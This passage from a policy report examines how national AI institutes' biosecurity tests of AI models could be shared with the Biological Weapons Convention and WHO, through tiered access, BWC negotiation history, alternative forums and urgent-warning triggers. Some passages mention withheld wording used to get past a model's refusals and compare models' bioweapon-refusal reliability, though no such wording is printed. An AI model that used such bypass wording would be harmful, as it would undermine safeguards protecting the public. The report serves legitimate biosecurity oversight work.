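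Most states parties that submit confidence-building reports already restrict access to them, and Article 11 of the International Health Regulations has WHO send states certain information about public health risks in confidence. Both arrangements rely on the good faith of a very large number of readers. That is reasonable for a list of laboratories or an outbreak report, but it would be reckless for a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards.

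### A graded scheme

States and institutes could start with three layers and decide which one each part of a result belongs in.

| Layer | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Methods, general findings with margins of error, the released models tested, an expiry date, and the reason for each omission |
| National contacts | A named official in each state that accepts written rules | The kind of task a model helps with, how broad types of safeguard performed, early notice of findings awaiting publication, and suggested precautions |
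| Institutes | Testers whose governments have an agreement with each other | Questions, answers, transcripts, ways around safeguards, and results for unreleased models |

Institutes should decide what to send the contacts based on how many offices will receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that each office has a 1% chance of leaking a given document, independently of the others. With ten offices, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 190 offices, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85%. Institutes should therefore assume that any document they send the contacts will leak. A leak might annoy a developer or spoil the timing of an announcement, but the document must not contain anything that would help someone make a weapon.

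That rule also means that states accused of having weapons programmes can be included. Excluding them would start a dispute, and a body that works by consensus could not override their objections. India has already asked for equal treatment in verification. If the contacts' layer contains nothing dangerous, every state can have it on the same terms. Trained scientists in a government programme would learn little from hearing that a model helps beginners, and they can test released models themselves. Rivals also agree most easily on findings about amateurs. In their joint statement in February, the American organisation NTI and the Chinese organisation CACDA describe misuse by non-state actors as a challenge "that no country can manage alone".

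Commercial material could go to the contacts only with the developer's consent. Developers may agree more readily if the document describes several companies' models together, since no single company would stand out. The BWC could not punish a contact who leaked, but an institute could stop sending documents to the contact's country. It could also give each contact a slightly different copy to help trace leaks.

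Institutes would share dangerous material only with each other, under their own countries' secrecy laws. They could not share it through the expert group run by NTI and Concordia AI, because its members may discuss only public information. An institute could follow the IAEA's practice by letting a visiting tester read the questions on its premises without taking a copy. Classified intelligence would move only between governments that already share it.

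The BWC's science committee should work from the public layer. Forman and colleagues want the advisory mechanism to share its advice among states parties, build trust with them and demonstrate transparency. Its members would struggle to do that if they based their conclusions on documents most governments could not read.

### A harmless example

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model helps beginners rescue a failed culture of baker's yeast. It recruits 200 beginners and gives half the model. Forty-five people with the model succeed, compared with 30 without it. These figures are invented.

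The public layer would report success rates of 45% and 30%, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 28). It would name the model, describe the participants and give a date after which readers should no longer rely on the result. It would also state that the institute had withheld the photographs used in the test so that developers could not train models on them.

The national contacts would learn that nearly all the benefit came from the model's interpretation of photographs of the culture, and very little from its written advice. With the developer's permission, they might also learn that a free model due the following month could interpret such photographs just as well. Only other institutes would see the photographs, the marking guide, the conversations and the wording that got the model to answer after it had refused.

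If the subject were a dangerous microbe, a health ministry could use the public version alone to tell laboratory oversight boards to stop assuming that a failed culture will prevent an untrained person from succeeding, and to give more attention to who can obtain the starting material. The contact's version would also include the finding that controls on written advice would miss most of the problem. Neither version would contain instructions an amateur could use to rescue the culture.

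The example also shows a problem with the scheme. "The model reads photographs well" is a useful hint to someone who has only tried typing questions. That doesn't matter for yeast, but if the test involved a dangerous microbe, the institute might have to move the sentence to the institutes' layer, and the contacts would lose the most practical information in their document.

### Would the public layer say too little?

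A general finding such as "AI helps beginners somewhat" does not help a government decide what to do, and a sceptical delegate could fairly say the same of many statements that institutes now publish. If states agreed beforehand on thresholds and responses, as participants in the Paris workshop run by RAND and NTI recommended for testers, they could act on whether a result crossed a threshold.

In the yeast example, the threshold might be a gain of ten percentage points. The best estimate of 15 passes it, but the low end of the interval, 2, does not. States would need to decide in advance which figure counts, or each government could pick the one that suited it. A result above the threshold would then lead to an agreed step, such as a check on whether suppliers verify their customers. The public would not need to see the test's questions.

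Some useful findings are already safe to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A ministry choosing a model for its public universities could respond by adding its own filter or choosing another model. An attacker could use the finding to decide which model to try, but could also discover that in an afternoon without it. The larger difficulty is political, because the article uses the finding to argue that Chinese open models are riskier than American ones. Chinese officials would want to see the method before accepting the finding, as American officials would if an American model had done worse.

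The decisive evidence would often remain secret, so adding detail to the public layer would not solve this trust problem. States need ways to check an institute without reading its dangerous material. The Hindustan Times article suggests a similar approach for DNA suppliers, in which customers could confirm that a supplier's accreditation was still valid without seeing sensitive data. It also says that the agency that helps a supplier should not also grade it. The same concern applies to AISI, which both tests developers' safeguards and helps fix them.

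For open-weight models, outside scientists could write harmless questions with known answers and ask the institute to run them at the settings it used for its secret test. If they had the computing power, they could run the same questions themselves and compare the scores. Matching scores would show that the institute ran models competently and reported what it found, though they would not prove that the secret test was sound.

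Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, so a state without its own institute would have to rely on a second institute that had read the questions and seen the results to confirm them. Confirmation from a country with no leading developer to protect, such as Kenya, would be more convincing than the British and American institutes vouching for each other.

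## Can states agree, and act in time?

The BWC's states parties would have to approve any formal scheme for sharing test results through the convention, and they decide by consensus. At the start of December 2026 they had five working days left to finish a package of measures they had been negotiating for almost four years. The package includes the science advisory mechanism, so most plans for linking national testing to the convention depend on the package.

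### From the failed protocol to the last week of talks

In 2001 the United States announced that it could not accept the verification protocol then under negotiation. Several delegations wanted to continue, but the talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them, according to Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025). Some delegations now want every new BWC body to decide by consensus. Guthrie wonders how many of those delegates know what their predecessors said about consensus in 2001.

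At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, states parties put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. They created the Working Group, gave it seven topics and 60 days of substantive meetings over four years, and encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

In December 2024, delegations considered holding a special conference to create two mechanisms, one for science advice and one for cooperation under Article X, without waiting for the 2027 Review Conference. According to Guthrie (2025), Russia stopped the plan near the end of the session by offering an interpretation of the Working Group's mandate that the vast majority of states did not share. The session closed without any attempt at a procedural report, the routine record of who met and when.

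A year later the Working Group tried to adopt its final report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, warned delegates that failure would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest. When the session ended on 12 December 2025, delegates had reached only page 21 of the 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the text.

The annual Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday and ended by evening. Delegates adopted an agenda but reached no consensus on the programme of work or the rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Without rules of procedure, they could not discuss anything of substance. That report does not name the state that objected, but CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) identifies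 it as Russia, which had raised the same objections in the two previous years. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, said the lack of discussion could reduce confidence in the convention.

Delegations submitted 44 working papers, many in place of speeches they could not give. One was from the United States, but it is unconfirmed whether it covered the US idea of using AI to verify the treaty.

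Russia's objection concerns how observers may take part, which matters for any link to national AI testing. WHO and the European Union applied to attend the December meeting as observers. If observers could attend but not speak, an official from WHO or the EU AI Office could listen to states discuss an evaluation but could not correct a mistake about it.

Progress was faster in 2026. Delegations had agreed on about 60% of the draft, formally or informally, at the start of the February session and 75% by the end. After two days of the August session, the chair, Ambassador Meyer, said the text had advanced by only two percentage points. He called this "unacceptable" and sent delegates into small groups, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. After the session, the support unit put the agreed share at 93.5%.

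That figure overstates how close the Working Group is to success. It includes text that delegates have agreed only informally, and in August several of them refused to confirm paragraphs in the main hall that they had accepted in smaller meetings. Much of the main body of the report is also a factual record of dates, mandates and office-holders, which delegates were unlikely to dispute. Meyer had said in February that the unresolved passages "may be the most difficult parts".

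The Working Group's tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The states parties meet from 14 to 16 December and are also due to set the dates of the Review Conference then. The results of both meetings are pending. CBW Events reports that Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that states would then commit another four years of money and staff to a similar process.

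Diplomats often make their final concessions in the last days of a negotiation, as they did at other talks in Geneva in November 2026. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who also work by consensus, were discussing autonomous weapons. Russia's procedural objections had forced them to cancel several formal meetings that week, but after talking past four in the morning they agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). They did not decide whether the accord would be legally binding.

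Campaigners called that result a delay. A similar compromise would work quite well for a link with the institutes, because BWC member states could create the science mechanism in 2027 and leave the legal status of verification for later.

### What remains open

In August, Meyer set aside the subjects of consensus, the role of the annual meeting, and sanctions because they kept blocking everything else. Delegates are also divided over verification.

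Delegates disagree about whether the new mechanisms should take all their decisions by consensus. Supporters see consensus as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while opponents point out that it gives each state a veto. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some who want the scientists to report by consensus would accept a text that records the scientists' disagreements. Without that allowance, one government's nominee could delay a finding about an AI model developed in that country.

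Some states want to let the annual meeting make decisions that keep the convention up to date, while others would reserve that power for the Review Conference. The dispute matters most if the Review Conference fails to agree. For example, if it could not choose the members of the Reporting Committee in 2027, the science mechanism might stall for five years.

The Eighth Review Conference could not agree on a work programme in 2016, so it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one for the next three years. But states parties have not held a substantive annual meeting since 2022, so giving the annual meeting a similar power to rescue the mechanism would help little if Russia kept blocking the rules of procedure.

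**Sanctions and export denials.** Many importing countries want a way to challenge another state's refusal to sell them equipment or materials, while exporting countries want to keep the right to decide for themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. BWC documents call the broader subject "unilateral coercive measures", which essentially means economic and trade sanctions. States have argued about it at every Review Conference. In August they agreed a paragraph on transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences said, but part of the text remained open. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out transfer controls as deeply contested.

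**The legal status of verification.** States agree that the Review Conference should set up a new working group on compliance and verification, open to all of them. The group would meet for 20 working days a year. States disagree about whether the group's mandate should refer to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase the 2022 conference chose because it left the question open. Some delegations say no effective verification system could be voluntary, while others think a binding core could have voluntary additions.

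China called for a legally binding protocol in a November 2025 policy paper. By the end of the August session, the small group on verification had agreed on almost all of its remaining sub-paragraphs about what the new working group might discuss, partly by borrowing language from Article I.

An institute could send its findings to a science committee no matter how states settle the verification question. But the committee has to wait until they settle it, because delegations treat the whole report as a single package.

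### What Russia, Iran and the United States object to

Most of what is known about these three states' positions comes from Guthrie's notes on the public meetings. He reports what delegations said they wanted, which may differ from what their governments would finally accept.

Russia's main procedural objection is to observers addressing BWC meetings. On substance, it wants to clearly separate peaceful cooperation under Article X from help for the victims of an attack under Article VII, whereas most states think the same work can serve both. It also wants the text to distinguish what states must do from what they may do, and it wants states to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad.

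Russia denies that it is the inflexible party. In February its delegate said it was ready to show the "level of flexibility that other delegations demonstrate", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The French delegate had just told the meeting that France had reached its limit and was waiting for an answer from Paris. But Russia's procedural objections in December 2024 seemed to Guthrie a way to prevent substantive discussion.

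Iran argues that the Working Group should treat all seven of its topics equally. Guthrie calls this a long-held, substantive position, but asks what equal treatment would mean in practice, since nobody has suggested that the confidence-building measures need their own working group. He is more critical of Iran's methods, writing that it blocked consensus to weaken the results of the last two Review Conferences, and that in December 2025 it repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions.

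A week before the August session, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, and their communiqué mentioned the BWC. As a result, each country may now support the other's objections.

The United States proposed in February that verification should cover only the central ban in Article I and the duty in Article II to destroy or divert existing weapons. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, and others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. In August the Americans raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" and objected to letting anyone but states parties pay into the cooperation fund. Guthrie thought the second objection suggested a change in American policy, though the delegation did not explain it clearly.

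American positions have changed before. In 2022 the United States advocated endorsing the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, but by 2026 it wanted the reference to them deleted. Such changes can be helpful, and states do not always side with their usual allies. At lunchtime on the last day in August, the United States and Iran both asked for more time to consider a compromise on confidence-building measures, and delegates adopted an updated version that afternoon.

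None of these reported objections concerns the testing of AI models. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a link, because the states most likely to block the package have not publicly opposed this part of it. But the institutes cannot do much to resolve the objections, since better evaluations would not change a government's view of sanctions or observers.

### The bargain over Article X

Delegations have been negotiating the science mechanism together with a mechanism for international cooperation and assistance, in a fairly simple political exchange. Many developing countries want the equipment, training and money for the peaceful use of biology that they were promised under Article X, and they are wary of a package that mainly brings them more scrutiny. Richer states tend to be keener on science advice and verification, and would pay for much of the cooperation.

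Some delegates think the two mechanisms need equal prominence, so the draft gives them a similar structure. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs, mostly to make the two texts match. The cooperation mechanism would have an Advisory Group open to all states and a smaller Steering Group to oversee its work in detail. When Meyer brought up the support unit's new staff in February, one delegate did not want to settle how many would work on science before knowing how many would work on cooperation. Canada reminded the meeting that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" when it accepted a compromise on a separate set of paragraphs.

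The fund for cooperation is now one of the obstacles to the science committee. States first discussed financing the fund through assessed contributions, the compulsory shares that finance the convention. They moved to voluntary payments to win donors' support, which India called a concession. The Netherlands wants the EU, which is not a state party, to be able to contribute, and said that Dutch money was unlikely otherwise. The American objection prevents EU contributions for now. In August, every other delegation that spoke on this point in the main hall favoured a wider pool of donors.

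Donors' influence is another problem. One proposal would let a state party observe the Steering Group if it gave more than 10% of the fund's annual target. Donors that are not states parties would have to give more than 20%. Some delegates thought this would give donors too much power, while others thought fewer donors would contribute without it. Russia repeated its objection to letting observers speak.

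One criticism of this bargain is that advice on AI could fail because of a dispute over who may observe a committee on development projects. However, some of the assistance would also make the advice more useful, since a government without laboratory inspectors or computing specialists could do little with an evaluation. The stronger criticism is that the fund might add nothing to the assistance that would have happened anyway. Guthrie suggests judging the fund by whether it attracts new money, and he found it striking how rarely delegates discussed that.

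Guthrie cites estimates that the whole package would cost two to three times the convention's current budget. That budget is tiny compared with those of the chemical and nuclear agencies, so the sum would be small for most treasuries. However, many governments hold their payments to international bodies at zero growth, so a delegation could accept the text in Geneva and later find that its finance ministry would not pay.

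Cassidy Nelson has suggested counting access to cloud computing as Article X assistance. This would add something to the exchange that developing countries may want and companies could supply. A university could use the computing power to design a vaccine or study an outbreak, and a health ministry could use it to check an institute's scores for an open-weight model. The provider would not have to ship hardware, which might avoid some arguments over export licences.

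Donating computing power would not avoid all disputes over access. A provider can cut off a customer in a day, and a country that lost access because of sanctions would complain just as it does about a refused shipment. Computing power can also run the biological design tools that worry the institutes, so donors would want to know who was using it and for what. Many recipients would accept ordinary customer checks but resist rules that applied only to them.

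The American objection also matters here. If only states parties could contribute to the fund, a cloud company would probably have to work through its government, and most of the large providers are American or Chinese. Nelson's idea is worth trying as a voluntary offer by one or two states, because the other 188 would not have to agree. The offer would help the negotiations more if a donor announced it before the last day of the December session.

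### How fast the models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counts 17 changes of the leading model in the 29 months from February 2024 through June 2026, or about one every seven or eight weeks. The table applies that rate to the BWC's proposed timetable.

| Step at the BWC | Time it takes | Changes of leading model in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for convening a temporary working group | 60 days | about 1 |
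| Interval between the Review Group's reports | 1 year | about 7 |
| Interval between Review Conferences | 5 years | about 35 |

If findings arrived evenly through the year, the average one would wait six months for the next annual report, and the lead would change three or four times in that period. A finding that needed a decision by the Review Conference would wait two and a half years on average, and the lead would change about 17 times. These waits do not include the time the institute spent on the test or the committee spent on its text.

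The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last one, and its lead may come from mathematics or programming and have little to do with biology. A report on whether models help novices with laboratory work could stay useful through several changes of leading model, provided it stated which models it covered. But AISI's results on laboratory troubleshooting came from models it tested in 2025, and the committee's first report might not appear until 2028, even if the December session succeeds and the Review Conference creates the committee in 2027.

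Delegates have recognized the need to act quickly. In February they agreed that a temporary working group should get 60 days' notice of a meeting, and that its members could shorten this if they could all meet sooner. The 60 days do not include the time needed to approve and fund the group. An earlier proposal had provided for an "emergency meeting", but it would have started an argument about what counts as an emergency.

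Meyer told the August session that the Working Group might have to arrange for the 2027 conference to put some measures into effect at once. If that conference only started a new process, states might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, for anything to take effect.

### Slow rules and fast warnings

Defenders of the BWC can reply that a treaty body should not be expected to follow individual AI models. States could use their slow meetings to agree on standing rules, and leave urgent warnings to institutes, health agencies and governments that can contact each other directly. A rule about what a state does after a warning need not name any model, so a new release would not make it obsolete.

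The convention itself is good evidence that this can work. Its central ban depends on purpose rather than a list, a principle known as the general purpose criterion. The ban therefore applies to pathogens discovered since 1972, and it would apply to one designed with AI tomorrow.

However, a ban is easier to write in this way than an instruction. "Never make a biological weapon" needs no updating, but "tell other states when a model becomes dangerous" requires someone to define "dangerous", and a threshold written in 2027 may make no sense in 2030. States would therefore have to give some body the power to update the details, which would revive the dispute over the annual meeting.

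Separating the rules from the warnings would still solve most of the timing problem. If an institute found that a free model gave amateurs real help with a dangerous step, it should warn other governments within days, and the warning need not go through a committee in Geneva. Through the BWC, states could agree in advance to read such warnings and consider how to respond. Reviewing that agreement every five years would be tolerable.

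The reply depends on someone else being able to pass on the warnings. Governments in the institutes' network can probably reach one another quickly, but most states parties are outside it. Without an agreed list of contacts, those states would hear about the model from the press.

### Other places to take the findings

Some people who follow the talks have begun to think about what happens if the Working Group fails. In August, Guthrie heard individual delegates, though not whole delegations, wonder whether another forum would do more to control biological weapons.

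He names the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Its parties could take up the investigation of alleged attacks and the scientific advice that investigators need. An institute could contribute by assessing how much a model could have helped the attacker. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so its parties would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation fund. That would make agreement easier but give developing countries less reason to take part.

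But the Protocol covers only the use of biological weapons, so it is poorly suited to early warnings. It also has no secretariat, budget or regular meetings, so its parties would have to build almost everything that the BWC's Working Group has spent four years designing. Russia and Iran are also parties to the Protocol, and changing the venue would not oblige them to be more flexible.

The UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism already has a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. A government could nominate someone from its AI institute to examine records of a suspect's conversations with a model after an alleged attack. This would be sensible preparation and would not need a treaty conference. But the mechanism has no mandate to receive routine test results or warn states about a new model.

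The Security Council's 1540 Committee is better suited to the institutes' concern about amateurs and terrorist groups. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including those that never joined the BWC, to prohibit non-state actors from acquiring biological weapons and to control the materials needed to make them. The committee collects reports on national laws and matches states that need help with states that offer it. If the institutes found that AI made one step of an attack much easier, the committee could ask how each country controls that step, and could put a country with no law on DNA orders in touch with one that has such a law.

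The committee would be a poor judge of the evaluations. It has the same 15 members as the Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, and it also works by consensus. Its few experts were recruited to study laws and export controls. The resolution does not mention AI, and because it is about non-state actors, it would barely apply to a finding on government programmes. It is still probably the best alternative to the BWC for general lessons about amateurs, because the legal duty already exists and states would not have to negotiate a new one.

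The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would know more about AI than most members of a BWC committee, but probably less about pathogens. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year on what AI can do and what risks it brings. The panel could compare the institutes' findings and explain to governments why two tests of the same model gave different results.

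The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. It might be able to report on how AI helps amateurs, but almost certainly not on state weapons programmes. The panel also has no authority over national laws, and its annual reports would come no faster than the BWC's. The BWC's own scientists could use the panel's work on AI and concentrate on the biology, if delegates allowed it. In February, delegations still disagreed about whether to name the outside organisations, such as WHO, that the science mechanism might work with.

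The dialogue between the United States and China may be the most promising of these venues for an urgent warning. The United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two countries develop most of the leading models. If an American tester found a serious biological risk in a free Chinese model, or the reverse, the governments could speak directly and perhaps persuade the developer to act without waiting for the other 188 states parties to agree.

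The two governments scheduled another exchange for no later than November, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place or whether biology was on the agenda. A channel for incidents might cover only events that have already happened, such as a cyberattack by a runaway AI system, and not a worrying test result. Either government could close it during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Most importantly, other countries take no part in the exchanges and have no right to know what the two governments tell each other. The health ministry of Uganda or Indonesia would learn of a dangerous model only if the United States or China chose to tell it, even if people in its country had already downloaded the model.

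## What a working link would contain

A link between national AI testing and the convention or WHO needs six parts: a mandate on both sides, a named contact in each country, a common form for results, rules on who sees what, a trigger for urgent warnings, and staff and money. Most of these already exist in some form, usually built for another purpose.

### A mandate on both sides

An institute can publish a report without asking anyone abroad, but its staff need a separate instruction to answer a foreign health ministry's questions about it. A minister could issue a one-page instruction, without any other state's agreement, requiring the institute to answer questions from BWC bodies and WHO within a set number of weeks and to give a reason whenever it refuses.

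The closest thing to a matching mandate in Geneva is in the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft report, in a part separate from the science mechanism. That part would have the support unit seek the views of scientific and technical experts from all regions, and hold panel sessions where appropriate. Institute staff would clearly qualify as experts. But the unit would have to do this "within existing mandates and available resources", and the paragraph provides no way for delegates to ask an expert further questions after the panel.

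WHO is further along because it can already ask its advisory group how an institute should report a finding, provided it has renewed the members' appointments.

### A named national contact

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) makes the clearest proposal for national contacts. INHR presented it to delegates in a 45-minute session before the morning meeting on 12 December 2025, the last day of that year's talks. Its 20 recommendations cover both general-purpose and biological models, but only harms that could have a global impact. Three are directly relevant to linking national testing with the Convention and the WHO.

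- Item 13 asks each government to create or designate an official technical contact inside the country, between its security agencies, its health and disease-control authorities, and its AI institute.
- Item 19 asks for an official focal point of the same kind between governments.
- Item 17 asks governments to strengthen the BWC by considering a process or mechanism that would give states parties scientific support on weapons risks associated with AI and other emerging technologies.

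One office should probably do the jobs in both items 13 and 19, because an official who receives a warning from abroad can do little with it if the disease-control agency does not respond to her. INHR does not specify who would keep the international list of contacts.

Item 17 is cautiously worded, and the states negotiating the science mechanism have already moved beyond considering one. Item 17 mainly adds an explicit mention of AI, which the October draft lacks. Item 20 is bolder and calls for governments to institutionalise information sharing about such threats, to support cooperation against terrorism.

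Fourteen organisations endorsed the text. They include Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in China, St Petersburg State University in Russia, the United Services Institution in India, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. Organisations in Poland, Switzerland and the UK also endorsed it.

These endorsements do not amount to agreement by governments. No foreign ministry or national AI institute is on the list, and a state university's endorsement does not commit the state. Three days after INHR's event, Russia's delegation blocked the rules of procedure for the annual meeting. The endorsements do suggest that the idea of a national contact is not tied to any one bloc, so a government could adopt it without appearing to take sides.

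Most governments would have something to build on. The Working Group's draft already refers to National Contact Points for the convention, who would tell other states about their country's priorities for capacity-building. A government could add AI to the contact point's duties, or to those of its focal point under the International Health Regulations. The official would still need to consult someone who can interpret an evaluation, and in a country without an institute that might be a university scientist.

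### A common form, and rules on who sees it

A form based on the STREAM reporting standard would need to show more plainly which part of an attack a result concerns. At UNIDIR's August 2026 dialogue, the verification organisation VERTIC and King's College London presented a method borrowed from nuclear safeguards. They mapped hypothetical routes from acquiring a biological agent to making a weapon, and listed what an outsider might observe at each stage.

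An institute could mark its result on a general map of this kind. A health official would then see that a finding about troubleshooting failed experiments does not measure how easily someone could get the agent. The map would have to stay coarse because a detailed one would help an attacker.

Biological models need some fields of their own. Teran, writing for NTI, described two online expert meetings in autumn 2024 that drew more than 50 people in total. Participants at one discussed a project to standardise the metadata that biological design tools record, so that DNA suppliers could better judge what a customer intends. Participants at the other emphasised developing and sharing third-party evaluations. In August 2026 NTI's evaluation group was still planning its reporting template, so two institutes that want a form soon should probably agree on one themselves and offer it to the group.

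States could also use the existing reporting form for the Convention's confidence-building measures. The Working Group's draft would start a review of these measures at the 2027 Review Conference and allow for new ones. The form could include one more question, on whether the country tests AI models for biological misuse and whom to contact about it. The answers would give the support unit an incomplete contact list, since many states send in no report.

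Access rules could follow the graded scheme, with one layer for the public, one for contacts and one for the institutes. The institutes decide what they release, so they can set the conditions for the contacts' layer without waiting for a treaty body.

### A trigger for urgent warnings

The early-warning part of a working link hardly exists. The October draft encourages states to use foresight and horizon scanning to give "early warning" of technologies that could be misused, but this is voluntary, and the draft sets no deadline and names no recipient for the warnings.

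The institutes could copy the pattern of the International Health Regulations, a short set of questions followed by a deadline. For an AI model, the questions might be these:

1. Did people without training do markedly better with the model at a step where they usually fail?
2. Can people outside the testing country already get the model?
3. Would a fix take the developer more than a few days, or be impossible?

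If the answer to all three questions is yes, the institute would have to warn the national contacts within, say, 72 hours. The institutes would have to agree beforehand what "markedly" means, for example a gain of at least ten percentage points. If the developer can correct the model in an afternoon, an ordinary report would be enough.

The trigger should go off rarely, because officials who received warnings with every new leading model would soon stop reading them. After a warning, they would need a second message if the developer fixed the problem or a later test failed to confirm it.

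### Staff and money

Two people could perhaps run a small link. A scientist at the institute would answer questions, and an official in Geneva would keep the contact list and chase replies. Neither position has a budget yet. According to CBW Events, delegates agreed in February 2026 to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from the states' compulsory contributions, and to let voluntary contributions help fund temporary working groups. That would help get an evaluator to a meeting in Geneva, but the institute would have to pay for the weeks that the evaluator's colleagues spend rewriting results for readers outside the field.

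The link should also last when the people involved change jobs. In August, according to CBW Events, delegates agreed that states parties could meet informally to replace a committee member who left mid-term, which avoids the cost of a formal meeting. The replacement might know nothing about AI. An institute would do better to make an office the contact, with a shared mailbox and a deputy, than to rely on one scientist's seat on the committee.

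### How governments nominate experts to the UN

The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks has no standing team. Governments nominate people and laboratories, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the roster. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes the roster's three categories.

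- Qualified experts can join the investigating team.
- Expert consultants advise on the whole operation, from planning and deployment to the final report.
- Analytical laboratories test for chemical, biological or toxin agents.

UNODA regularly sends all UN member states a formal note asking for nominations, and a government can make one at any time. In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

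An evaluator from an AI institute would fit best as a consultant, who could tell investigators early on which records to preserve. The institute does not fit the laboratory category, which exists for testing samples. Adding a category for AI testing would mean changing guidelines that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1990. The Assembly can decide by vote, so no single state could block the change. A lighter option would be to update the technical appendices, as happened for biology after two expert meetings in 2007.

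It is unconfirmed whether anyone from an AI institute is already on the roster. UNODA may be able to find out, because in April 2026 it asked everyone listed to update their details, partly to see which specialities are missing.

For early warnings, the mechanism's method of nominating experts is more useful than the mechanism itself. Any government can offer a name on a standard form, and no conference has to choose between candidates. The Working Group's draft proposes a similar arrangement for the confidence-building measures, in which states would nominate and pay for an informal network of experts to help other states complete their reports. States could list AI evaluators in the same way, so that a ministry without an institute could ask one of them what a result means.

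A roster can list many experts who are poorly prepared. UNODA has run seven basic training courses since 2022, and the one in Johannesburg in July 2026 trained 16 experts. If the others were about the same size, some 110 people have taken the course, or roughly one in six of the qualified experts. The training also depends on a few donors. Canada helped pay for all three courses that UNODA ran in the first seven months of 2026, and the UK helped pay for two of them. A link funded in the same way would be vulnerable to a budget cut by either government.

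### One finding followed through three routes

Suppose that in March 2028 an institute finishes a trial in which 200 beginners try to diagnose and fix a harmless laboratory procedure that failed. Of the 100 who have a newly released open-weight model, 60 succeed, compared with 40 of the 100 who have only the internet. The gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34. All of these figures are invented.

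Suppose also that the 2027 Review Conference created the science mechanism and that states have approved AI as a topic. According to the United Nations transcript, on 18 August 2026 delegates accepted a paragraph that would give governments 60 days to name their experts before the Review Group began work. In this example, the Review Group is assumed to meet every June and the Reporting Committee every September and March.

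| Step | Who is told | What they may do | Time after the finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any route:** the institute reports the result | Its own government and the developer | The developer can take down the model, but not copies already downloaded | Days | Exists |
| **BWC:** the government submits a working paper | All states parties | Read it and question the delegation | About 3 months, for the June meeting | Working papers exist; the June meeting is assumed |
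| The Review Group discusses it | One expert from each state that names one | Send a general review to the committee | 3 months | Assumed |
| The Reporting Committee studies it | Up to 25 experts | Write findings, or recommend a temporary group | 6 to 12 months | Assumed |
| The Review Group reports | All states parties | Change national rules, or discuss the report at their December meeting | 15 months; 21 for the discussion | Assumed |
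| **WHO:** the institute or a health ministry writes to WHO | WHO's staff | Put it to the advisory group, or not | Days | Possible today, with no agreed procedure |
| The advisory group discusses it | About 20 experts | Recommend precautions to WHO | Up to about 3 months | Exists, if WHO renewed the group |
| WHO publishes the meeting report | Anyone | Health ministries can alert laboratory oversight boards | About 2½ to 8 months | Exists, on the same condition |
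| **Network:** the institute tells a partner institute | One or two institutes | Check the data and rerun written questions | Days to weeks | A British–American memorandum exists; its use for this is unconfirmed |
| The UK, as coordinator, tells the other members | The rest of the network | Brief their own governments | Perhaps 2 weeks | Assumed |
| Members warn states outside the network | Up to 155 BWC states parties | Warn laboratories and suppliers | No deadline | Assumed |

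The BWC route is slow mainly because the Review Group meets once a year and would handle the finding twice. The committee could meet online between those meetings to draft faster, but the finished text would still have to wait until the following June. A temporary working group would take more time and could easily delay the report into 2030.

The WHO times depend on the advisory group still meeting about every three months and on WHO publishing its reports as quickly as it did in 2024. The review period for the 2022 framework would be over by then, so new advice would probably have to go into a separate note or the self-assessment tool.

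The network is fastest, and its members could check the result before anyone acted on it. A partner institute could go through the raw data in a few days and look for simple explanations, such as more experienced people ending up in the group with the model, though repeating the trial would take longer. States outside the network would still depend on a member choosing to tell them.

With national contacts and a trigger, the warning would come earlier. In the example, the answer to all three trigger questions is yes, so the contacts would receive a warning in March 2028, three months before the working paper. They could immediately ask suppliers to check more closely who was buying starting materials. The science committee could then spend its year on slower questions, such as whether several models now have the same effect and which national rules should change. Because the interval is wide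 (6 to 34 points), the first warning should also include the caveat that the effect may be small.

### What could start now

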